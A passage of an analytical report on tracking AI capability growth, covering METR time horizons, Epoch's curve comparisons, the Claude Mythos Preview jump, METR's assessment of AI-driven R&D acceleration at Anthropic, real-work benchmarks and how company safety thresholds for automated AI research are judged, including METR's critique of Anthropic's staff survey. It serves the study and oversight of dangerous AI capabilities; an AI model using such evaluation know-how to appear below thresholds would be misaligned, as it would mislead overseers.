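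OpenAI's released models stayed well below the 13-hour limit. METR's horizons for GPT-5.2 (released in December 2025) and GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) were both about 6½ hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and METR later put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, at 16 hours or more. A 13-hour limit for the whole industry would therefore have been wrong within five months. But METR had used the growth of OpenAI's models to set a limit for OpenAI, so these results do not refute its projection.

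The change of task suite in January 2026 complicates even this comparison, because it raised GPT-5's measured horizon by 55%. If the projection had risen in proportion, the limit would have been about 21 hours, or about 17 after the largest reduction from METR's March correction. A horizon of "at least 16 hours" could be above or below either figure. A fair test of a forecast needs the same tasks and the same calculation for both the forecast and the result, or at least a few older models measured both ways so that evaluators can convert between them.

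### How the start date and the models affect the trend

Whether a model seems ahead of the trend can depend on the trend's start date. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimates that METR's time horizon was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer record. A model released in late 2025 could therefore be well ahead of the long-term trend but in line with the 2025 trend.

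Readers also confuse these trends. Newsroom America said METR's original plot showed a doubling every four months, but the headline figure for the whole period was seven months. Evaluators cannot always extend a newer trend backwards, either. METR (2026) could not compare growth on its old and new suites over the full period because it had not re-estimated the horizons of models from before 2023.

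The trend also depends on which models it includes. The industry's best score can start rising faster even if no company is improving faster. Suppose company A scores 150 on an index and gains 12 points a year, while company B scores 140 and gains 20. B overtakes A after 15 months, and the best score then grows by 20 points a year instead of 12. An analyst who looked only at the best score would find a clear trend break.

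Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* raises a similar possibility for AI companies' revenue. Total revenue growth had been rising as Anthropic, the faster-growing company, came to account for more of it. He considers it an open question whether Anthropic can keep growing as fast once it has most of the revenue and less market share left to win.

### Epoch's test of eight curves

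Choosing a curve by argument is harder, because several may fit the past data about equally well. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves by how well they predicted later models. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured its errors over the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process.

The simplest curve was a single straight line. Another allowed the line to change slope at one date, and a third used separate lines for reasoning models and other models. The remaining five curved upwards at different rates, and the most extreme was a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. For METR's time horizon, Epoch used the logarithm, so a straight line means a constant doubling time.

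Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Separate trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions overall. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

The fourth measure, an index based on the coding benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. On this benchmark, models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no external tools, and recent training has not focused on these conditions. The benchmark also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a break in the trend.

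Epoch checked whether more frequent releases had made progress look faster than it was, and its broad conclusions held. But several of the upward-bending curves fit nearly as well as the separate lines, so Epoch could not settle on a precise growth rate. The test is therefore much better evidence for an acceleration than for any particular forecast. Analysts also adopted the split between reasoning and other models only after the change, so nobody could have used it in early 2024 to anticipate that change, and it doesn't help predict the next break.

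A trend line through all models since 2023 sets too low a standard for judging a new model, so many ordinary reasoning models would look like trend breaks. A line through reasoning models alone is a fairer comparison for today's models, but its predictions are less certain because it has fewer points.

### The jump to Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its own version of the ECI showed scores rising along a nearly straight line until that model, which was well above it. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports how much the estimated acceleration depended on where Anthropic placed the break:

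| Break placed at | Growth before, points per year | Growth after, points per year | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 times |

The growth before the break is almost the same in both rows. The growth after it differs because the later break leaves only about two months of data, so its estimate depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview's score. If that score were a few points too high by chance, the estimated acceleration would be far too high.

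Forecasting AI Futures also read approximate scores from Anthropic's chart, about 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview. Eight points in 61 days is about 48 points a year, three times the earlier pace. This differs from both of Anthropic's estimates, partly because the readings are rough and partly because a fitted line need not pass through Opus 4.6's score. The same jump can therefore support a claim that progress is roughly two, three or four times as fast as before.

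It could also have been a single step, after which growth returned to its old rate. Telling a single step from a lasting acceleration requires scores from later models. A score of 161 would rise to about 169 in half a year if growth returned to 15.7 points a year, 175 if it continued at 28.8, and 195 if it continued at 67.4.

Gary Marcus observed that Mythos Preview was not far off the trend on the public ECI. This is consistent with Anthropic's chart, because the public index includes every developer's models, and a model can be far above its own company's trend while being close to the industry's. Anthropic's data were the right ones for judging whether Anthropic had sped up, but the public data were better for judging whether the model was an unusual advance over other developers' models.

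### METR's study of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the most detailed outside study of such an acceleration so far. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, reviewed internal data and held about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, and that METR accepted no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

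METR's central estimate is that Anthropic's scores on its own index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8). The Associated Press report carried by NDTV said that Anthropic's models gained as much on benchmarks in the past year as they had between October 2023 and October 2025. The new rate is about 29 points a year, close to Anthropic's lower estimate from the spring and far below 67.4, so it does not support the extreme reading of the Mythos jump.

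According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), including unreleased models raised the estimate slightly from the 1.7 in Anthropic's safety document for Claude Haiku 5.5. These models mattered more for the explanation, because they are evidence against a single jump at Mythos followed by a return to the old trend, as Mowshowitz argued.

A jump may still be part of the explanation. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart with different models and break dates. A jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also matched the data well. The multiple was 1.69 if the faster growth started ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to allow time for the model to affect research. This exercise is informal, but it shows that the chart is not enough to tell how much of the rise was a jump and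 how much was faster growth. The difference matters for predicting the next model, because faster growth would continue while a one-time jump would not repeat.

Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR varied its choices of analysis. The lower end is well outside the confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which covers uncertainty within one analysis but not the choice between analyses. An estimate of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. METR's overall judgement was that the rate had roughly doubled but could plausibly be 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. That judgement summarises the evidence better than the interval does.

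### Was the earlier rate unusually low?

An acceleration of 1.9 times could come from a fast year or from a slow period before it. METR listed an unusually low growth rate between 2023 and 2025 as a reason its estimate might be too high. When it included all developers' models, the acceleration was 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations, which are that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

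After the study appeared, nostalgebraist offered a more specific version of the objection in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread opened in 2024. The industry's best ECI score began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived, but that acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when their growth rate also roughly doubled. Each company therefore sped up once, and the industry is not moving at four times its original pace. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from large-scale training of reasoning models as OpenAI had, but later.

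This fits Epoch's finding about reasoning models and would help explain why the acceleration is smaller when METR includes every developer. It does not explain why Anthropic's change came so much later, and METR had other reasons, from its interviews and internal data, to think that AI was now speeding up the company's research. Future models should help to separate the explanations, because the growth rate should level off at about twice its old value if the cause was a delayed one-time benefit, but keep rising if AI is increasingly speeding up its own development. METR saw evidence that some growth rates had recently increased further, which favours the second explanation, but did not consider the question settled.

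### Could spending explain the rise?

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration, although higher spending is the obvious alternative explanation to AI assistance. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace has doubled and the effects of the causes add together, Anthropic would have been progressing at about 1.2 times its earlier rate without AI's contribution. METR thought that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

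Training computation is only one kind of spending. METR's report quotes eleven researchers, and dprkay counted two who pointed to hiring as a cause. One ranked it first, and the other put it in the top two. Companies also spend heavily on running AI models for their researchers. dprkay estimates that this spending doubled at OpenAI between 10 July and 15 August for the heaviest users, to about $7,500 a day for a researcher at the 90th percentile. That estimate may be based on public prices, so the true cost may be much lower.

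Spending of this second kind buys AI assistance, so it is not really a rival explanation. But if the acceleration depends on doubling this spending every few weeks, budgets will limit how long it can last unless the models become cheaper to run or need less supervision. Growth in hiring is a rival explanation, but there is too little published evidence to say how much it contributed.

Infobae reports that employees said in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but that METR considered these answers very weak evidence. The answers took little effort to give, and faster work by individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

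### The evidence that Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, this included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge what caused the acceleration. In one case that dprkay quotes, an Anthropic researcher's preferred explanation was a factor other than AI, which is redacted in the public version.

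METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its staff disagreed about it. The public can check the logic of the 1.9 estimate and the effect of other assumptions, but has to rely on METR's account of the causes. In the statement carried by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He has seen the evidence, but he is not an independent check because he co-founded Anthropic.

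If METR is right about the pace, learning that a new Anthropic model is "on trend" is less reassuring than it used to be. A model released sixty days after its predecessor should gain about 2.5 points at the old pace of 15.5 points a year, and almost 5 at the new pace of 29. A 5-point gain would therefore be twice what the old trend predicts but normal on the new one. An evaluator who keeps updating the trend could miss this change of pace, so it helps to also compare each model with a trend fixed at an earlier date. This is already a practical concern because METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July.

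## Whether a lead on test tasks carries over to real work

A new model's lead on a task suite matters for safety only if the model is also better at the engineering and research that people do in their jobs. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled may not carry over to real work either, because METR measured it with benchmarks. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) lists the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting human-level AI.

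Benchmarks may overstate how capable models are, and they may also misstate how much better a new model is than the last. These are separate errors, as the table shows for two hypothetical models.

| | Horizon of old model | Horizon of new model | New divided by old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test tasks | 10 hours | 40 hours | 4 |
| Real work, if horizons are 30 times shorter for both | 20 minutes | 80 minutes | 4 |
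| Real work, if they are 30 times shorter for the old model and 60 times for the new one | 20 minutes | 40 minutes | 2 |

In the second row, the gap cancels out of the ratio, as a constant error in human times does. An evaluator can ignore such a gap when judging only whether the new model is far ahead of the old one, but not when judging whether it could replace a researcher. In the third row, the gap has widened, so a fourfold lead on the tests is only a twofold lead in real work.

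### What METR's tasks leave out

Kwa and colleagues named five systematic differences between METR's tasks and real ones, which Witkin quotes in his critique:

- Software scores every task automatically, which leaves less room for open-ended problems and value judgements.
- The agent never has to cooperate or compete with other agents.
- Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource.
- Few tasks punish a single mistake.
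- The surroundings hardly change unless the agent changes them.

They also broke these differences down into 16 "messiness" factors and scored every task that takes people a minute or more on them. No model they tested succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been METR's main result, and he has a good case if the aim is to describe how capable the models of early 2025 were. But Kwa and colleagues also found that success rates had risen at a similar pace on the messier and cleaner halves, which is consistent with a constant gap. This is only mildly reassuring, because software had to be able to score even the messiest tasks in the suite.

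Automatic scoring also leaves out much of what makes code usable. In August 2025 METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two open-source projects. The model's code passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of the tasks, but METR judged none of it ready to add to the projects without further work. Common faults included missing tests and documentation, and poor code quality.

This gap could distort a comparison in either direction. A new model that has learned to document and test its work would be more useful than a predecessor with the same automatic score, while a model trained mainly to pass tests could score higher without producing more usable code. METR's comparison covered only one model, so it can't show which has happened since.

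### Two trials with software developers

METR's randomised trial directly measured how AI affected developers' real work. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks they needed to do on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. They took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval: 2 to 39% longer).

The data come from February to June 2025, when the best models already had time horizons of an hour or more, so good results on METR's test tasks did not guarantee that developers would work faster. But the finding applies only to the tools of early 2025 and to developers who knew their code unusually well. It does not show how the models of late 2026 affect developers' work.

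METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and a larger group of 57 developers, who worked on more than 800 tasks. Developers who returned from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less. Neither result was statistically significant. METR also considers the data unreliable because many more developers than in the first trial declined to take part, not wanting to work without AI. Those developers probably gain the most from it, so their absence makes the benefit look too small. In a statement quoted in *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, METR said AI was probably speeding developers up more than in early 2025, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

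An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), supports METR's concern about selection. It estimated a speedup of 6% over the whole sample and 12% on tasks that the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers can apparently predict where AI will help, so if they keep those tasks out of an experiment, it misses some of the largest gains.

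AI went from adding 19% to the returning developers' time to cutting it by 18%, a relative reduction of about 31% (0.82 / 1.19 ≈ 0.69). The record time horizon rose roughly fivefold over a similar period. The trial data are too weak to convert reliably between the two, but a large multiple on METR's scale may well save people much less time than it suggests, because developers still have to describe the task, wait for the result and check it.

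### Agents on unpublished research questions

Research is harder to test than programming because often nobody knows the right answer in advance. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) addressed this by using questions from papers that were not yet public. An agent tries to answer a paper's central question without being able to look up the findings. The paper's authors, who have spent months on the same problem, then grade the result.

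They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One studied the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other presented a way to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike what it was built for. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own model usage, additional credit for GPU experiments, and full web access.

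The authors gave the resulting papers 2 and 1 on a six-point scale, both clear rejections. Yet the agents had handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the papers. The only technical problem they could not solve was a bug in the harness, which Kirgis and colleagues fixed. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve, so even specialists had underestimated the agents' engineering ability.

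The agents failed mainly because of poor judgement. The persona agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own, but dropped the most ambitious ones after quick tests on small or artificial datasets. Each had an AI reviewer that never accepted a draft and raised many of the objections the human graders later made. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

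Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness and saw nearly all of the same failures, so a poor harness is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. This could have lowered the agents' scores by a point, but it probably does not explain why they were so low.

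The study shows a lot about what these agents could not do, but little about how much better one model is than another. Sol and Opus 4.8 both produced work well below the standard for publication, and a considerably better researcher might have been rejected too. Kirgis and colleagues also point out that nobody knows how much of the work at leading AI companies consists of such open-ended questions rather than improving a known measure. If most of it is improving a known measure, a lead on test tasks should carry over fairly well.

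Agents may have begun to contribute ideas. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, and one credited Codex with key insights. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea. These are a few people's recollections, but they concern the ability that Kirgis and colleagues' agents lacked.

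### OpenAI's and Google's records of real tasks

AI companies can also measure how often agents succeed at tasks that their own researchers needed done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, grouped researchers' requests by the estimated time a human would need and used an AI classifier to judge their outcomes. OpenAI left out requests whose outcome was uncertain, which probably removed much of its most open-ended research. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but a human intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks estimated at 4 to 8 hours.

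OpenAI's update in November, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), reported how often agents succeeded on their own:

| Estimated human time | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In September OpenAI announced an "automated research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That description depends heavily on human direction, since in the October figures agents working alone failed at about two-thirds of tasks that take a person most of a day.

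Success also varied with the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, also reports 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building training and evaluation environments.

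OpenAI warned that some of the improvement since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over. This is a real possibility because, according to its September post, agents' work on monitoring and technical help had grown notably since January, and agents succeed most often at these two kinds of work. Suppose researchers delegate only serving code and monitoring. If monitoring goes from 50% to 70% of requests, the average success rate rises from 52% to about 63% even if the model doesn't improve. OpenAI's overall figures could therefore make a new model look better than it is, unless OpenAI also reports how the success rate changed within each kind of work.

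Google DeepMind published a similar chart when it announced Gemini 4 Argon, but for one period only, so the chart cannot show a trend.

### Naam's argument about level and growth

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam uses these records to argue that benchmarks badly overstate both what AI can do and how fast it is improving. By his reading of the charts, agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure was adjusted upward for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faulty tools. Horizons converted from the ECI are roughly 6 hours (41 times Google's figure) and 9 hours (33 times OpenAI's).

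Naam attributes the gap to how benchmark tasks are selected. Benchmarks need tasks that software can mark as right or wrong, and many tasks in ordinary work can't be marked that way. He adds that the gap is widening, citing OpenAI's 80% horizon, which grew much more slowly than METR's trend between June and October.

His comparison is valuable because it uses work that somebody wanted done. But a 33-fold gap would measure how much the benchmarks overstate performance on real work only if human help, task length and impossible requests were counted the same way on both sides.

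Differences in human help are the smallest problem. METR's agents work alone, and OpenAI's November figures also count only successes without human help. The two still differ somewhat because a researcher may step in before an agent can correct itself, while METR lets the agent continue until it submits an answer or reaches its limit.

Task length matters more. METR's task lengths come mostly from contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to complete tasks in METR's own code. OpenAI refers only to the time "a human" would take. If OpenAI's estimates are for a researcher who knows the company's code, the 33-fold gap shrinks to between 2-fold and 7-fold. Naam accepts that the difference in expertise could account for up to a factor of ten and argues that the gap is larger than that, though on METR's small sample it might not be.

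Impossible requests have a surprisingly large effect on 80% horizons. METR tries to remove impossible tasks, but researchers sometimes make requests that are badly described or turn out to be impossible. The table applies METR's formula, with a slope of 1, to a model whose 50% horizon on solvable tasks is 8 hours.

| Share of requests that nobody could complete | Measured 50% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
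|---|---|---|
| None | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| 10% | 6.4 hours | 1 hour |
| 15% | 5.6 hours | 30 minutes |

If 15% of requests are impossible, the agent must complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and it can do that only on short tasks. Naam adjusts for this, but the resulting 80% horizon depends heavily on estimating the share of impossible requests correctly.

### How much the real tasks say about growth

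A constant share of impossible requests would shorten every model's horizon by the same factor, so it would not change the growth rate. But the share could rise if researchers trust agents more and give them vaguer requests. According to the table, a rise from 10% to 15% halves the 80% horizon but shortens the 50% horizon by only an eighth. Slow growth in the 80% horizon could therefore come partly from changes in what people ask for.

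OpenAI's figures for longer tasks show faster growth than Naam describes. In October, agents succeeded at 35% of tasks of 4 to 8 hours, more than the 23% they had managed in March on tasks half as long. At that modest success rate, the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months. METR's formula, fitted to the two success rates for each month, gives rough horizons for comparison:

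| | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which falls between METR's four-month and seven-month trends. The 80% horizon would take about a year and a half to double. Two data points are very few for fitting a curve, and the 80% values are far below the lengths of the tasks used to estimate them. Still, the results are consistent with Naam's view that reliable performance has grown slowly.

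OpenAI's benchmark results over the same period implied faster growth in horizons. iXBT reports that the company's leading models have gained 16.4 points a year on its internal version of the ECI since August 2025. That is 9.6 points in seven months, which should have made horizons 3.8 times as long if they double with every 5 points. On these rough figures, the benchmarks overstated growth by a factor of 1.4 at 50% success and 2.9 at 80%.

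Naam is therefore probably right that some of a lead on test tasks disappears in real work, but how much depends on how reliable the model has to be. Researchers who check everything an agent produces can use one that succeeds half the time, and for them the benchmarks were fairly accurate. An agent that runs for hours without supervision needs a much higher success rate, and for that use the benchmark results were considerably better than what OpenAI's researchers got.

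### Real-work baselines for the next model

OpenAI's task records are the most promising baseline for the next model because they already cover several months and separate tasks by length. For a fair comparison, OpenAI would have to save a sample of past requests with the code as it stood at the time, and run the old and new models on that sample. It could then report success for each kind of work, so that a change in what researchers delegate would not be mistaken for a better model. Google could do the same, but its single chart is a baseline only if the next chart uses the same method.

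For open-ended research, the new and older models could both work on the same questions from unpublished papers, with graders who do not know which model wrote which paper. The models have to run before the original papers appear, so each new comparison needs new questions and a new run of the older model. Each model-written paper also needs more than one grader, since two NeurIPS committees judging the same submissions disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models on a larger set of papers, which could provide the first usable baseline of this kind.

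Developer trials could compare the new model with the old one instead of comparing AI with no AI. This would remove the main reason developers refused to take part in METR's second experiment, which was having to work without AI. Maintainers who do not know which model helped could also decide whether the resulting code is good enough to merge. But the difference between two successive models is likely to be smaller than the difference between AI and no AI, so such a trial would probably need far more than the 800 tasks behind METR's last estimates, which were still very uncertain.

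## How large an advance must be to change a safety decision

AI companies tie their strictest safeguards to capability thresholds in their safety policies, so the advance needed to change a decision depends on how far the last model was from a threshold. A tenfold gain may change nothing if that model was far below the threshold, while a small gain may be enough if the model was just below it.

### What the thresholds compare a model with

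The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. Either of two things would show this to OpenAI's satisfaction. One is a research agent better than human scientists, and the other is new generations of models arriving in a fifth of the time they took in 2024 (about four weeks instead of 20) for several months in a row.

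The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels for machine-learning research. A model reaches one when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than it was historically, and the other when it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet a single threshold in Anthropic's policy. The first is a model that can replace the company's whole research staff, including engineers, at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two would at the baseline pace. The doubling counts only if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it and a continued trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

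| Threshold | What it compares | With what |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model's help to researchers | A human assistant, and researchers' work in 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical | A research agent, or the pace of progress | Human scientists, or five times the pace of 2024 |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | The pace of progress | The historical pace |
| Google DeepMind, automation | The model's work | Human research teams |
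| Anthropic, substitution | The model's work | All of Anthropic's research staff |
| Anthropic, pace | The pace of progress | Twice the baseline pace |

None of these thresholds depends on how a new model compares with its predecessor, so METR's conclusion that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art was not enough to show that Sol was below the Critical threshold.

The companies' thresholds also differ in size. METR estimates that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace. A doubling is right at Anthropic's threshold but far short of the fivefold speedup in OpenAI's definition of Critical.

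A doubled pace is also harder to reach than doubled productivity, as Anthropic's policy points out. Suppose half the time in a research project goes to writing code and half to waiting for experiments. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the project takes 55% as long, so it goes only about 1.8 times as fast. An engineer on that project could truthfully report a tenfold speedup in coding while the company is still below the threshold.

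### The older trigger, a multiple of effective compute

Anthropic used to require a full assessment of any new model that was "notably more capable" than the last model it had fully assessed. Its October 2024 policy defined this as at least four times the effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as extra computing power. Six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation also triggered an assessment.

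Each new model was compared with the last fully assessed model, so small steps could not add up unnoticed. After two successive models, each with 2.5 times the effective compute of the one before, the total increase would be 6.25 times, enough to trigger the assessment. The multiple determined when to look for danger, but it did not measure how close the model was to doing anything dangerous, so other tests were needed for that.

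Anthropic now publishes risk reports covering set periods, and its system cards state whether each new model crosses the research threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report. Anthropic once used a multiple of computing power, and now asks what a model can replace and how fast the company is moving. These questions address the danger more directly but are harder to answer with a number.

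### Arguing that a model is below a threshold

The simplest way to argue that a model lacks a dangerous capability is to show that it fails a task the capability requires. For example, if any system capable of automating AI research could also finish a certain software project, a model that cannot finish the project cannot automate AI research. This argument holds only if the task really is necessary and the model failed for lack of ability, rather than because of a faulty test or a poor harness. Once a model passes all the available tasks, the evaluator no longer has this evidence of safety, but passing does not show that the model is dangerous, because the tasks are usually much easier than the feared capability.

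Another argument relies on the margin between a model's capability and a dangerous level. In November 2025 METR put the upper end of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 50% time horizon at 350 minutes, and it considered even a 20-hour horizon too short to pose the dangers it was assessing. Twenty hours is more than three times that upper end. This argument can hold despite quite large errors, but it needs an upper limit on the model's horizon, which a saturated suite cannot provide.

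Evaluators can also support a safety decision by comparing the new model with one already judged safe. Anthropic (2026) found Claude Sonnet 5 below the research threshold because it was less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. Anthropic also placed Claude Opus 5 below the threshold and described its research capabilities as comparable to those of Mythos 5.

The case for Sonnet 5 is stronger. If it scored lower on every evaluation, the evaluations could still distinguish the two models, and a weaker model should not cross a threshold that a stronger one has not crossed. "Comparable" is less informative when tests saturate, because two models that score near the maximum look alike however much they differ. Anthropic also says, in a description reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5*, that Opus 5 was ahead of Mythos 5 on some evaluations. A model that is ahead on some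 tests and behind on others could be better at the tasks that matter for the threshold.

Any mistake about Mythos 5 also carries over to both cases. METR later found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by 15 July, nine days before the release of Opus 5. If they had, similarity to an existing Anthropic model was no longer reassuring. METR still agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low.

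### The staff survey behind Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Anthropic already had to base its case mainly on weaker evidence, a survey of 16 employees, because Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the company's tests of autonomy. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the case and its weaknesses in detail.

Anthropic wanted to show that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. It argued in steps:

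1. Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic (an L4 in the company's grades), and would not be able to within three months, even with modest improvements to its harness and tools.
2. A model that cannot do this cannot fully automate AI research.
3. AI research is an early proxy for other fields, so the risk from automated research in general was very low.

The survey was the main support for the first step. Five of the 16 employees initially chose an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and said they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the 16 believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

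One of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but it had counted the missing answer as a no. An accurate summary would have been that fifteen people thought reaching the threshold was unlikely, some of them only after a follow-up, and one did not answer.

METR rated the severity of each of its objections. It defined a significant issue as one that adds meaningful uncertainty to a claim but doesn't change the report's main conclusion, and a minor issue as one that is very unlikely to change it.

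| METR's objection | Severity |
|---|---|
| The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)" | Significant |
| Employees may be bad at judging how AI affects their work, and what a model could do with better tools | Significant |
| AI could speed up AI research dramatically without fully automating it | Significant |
| Anthropic gave no explicit argument that AI research is an early proxy for other fields | Significant |
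| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a negative one | Significant |
| Only 16 people responded | Minor |
| The title and wording suggested that the purpose was to rule the capability out | Minor |
| Anthropic followed up only with those whose answers implied more risk | Minor |

METR sensibly treats the answer options as a bigger problem than the number of people surveyed. Even if the fifteen were a random sample, their unanimity would be compatible with up to about 18% of the staff disagreeing. A larger survey would reduce that figure, but if a thousand employees had all chosen "less than 50%", readers still could not tell whether they meant 1% or 49%. METR suggested adding an option such as "less than 1%", or letting people enter any percentage.

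The survey's wording may have encouraged reassuring answers. Its title included "ASL 4", Anthropic's name for a stricter set of safeguards, and its opening line said that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling that level in or out. The most important question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Following up with only five people adds to the problem, because it can correct false alarms but not false reassurance. METR saw summaries of the follow-up conversations and found no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone.

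Anthropic's employees could have either overestimated or underestimated Opus 4.6. METR surveyed 349 technical workers in 2026. Their median estimates were that AI tools had raised the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 times, and METR was sceptical of increases that large. If Anthropic's employees overestimate AI in the same way, their survey answers may have made Opus 4.6 look closer to the threshold than it was. But feeling faster is different from forecasting what a model could do with better tools, and METR especially doubted forecasts from people who had spent little time with the model.

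The objection about acceleration would apply even if every employee answered perfectly. Suppose AI wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results, while people only chose the direction. The AI would not have fully automated research, and it might not be able to replace a researcher whose job includes choosing the direction, but it could still speed up AI progress enormously. A model that cannot replace a researcher could therefore still pose the danger the threshold is meant to address.

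METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6, because of its own test results and the months of public use without reports of automated research. It rated no objection as critical, but said it would probably have rated some that way without this outside evidence and further information from Anthropic. Some of the evidence that persuaded METR therefore did not exist when Anthropic released the model.

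METR published two versions of its review and recommends the original, which covers Anthropic's report as METR received it. The updated version doesn't mention the missing answer because METR expected Anthropic to correct its report. Anthropic made no redactions, though it had the right to veto publication. METR wants to limit that right to redactions in future.

### What Anthropic has changed since

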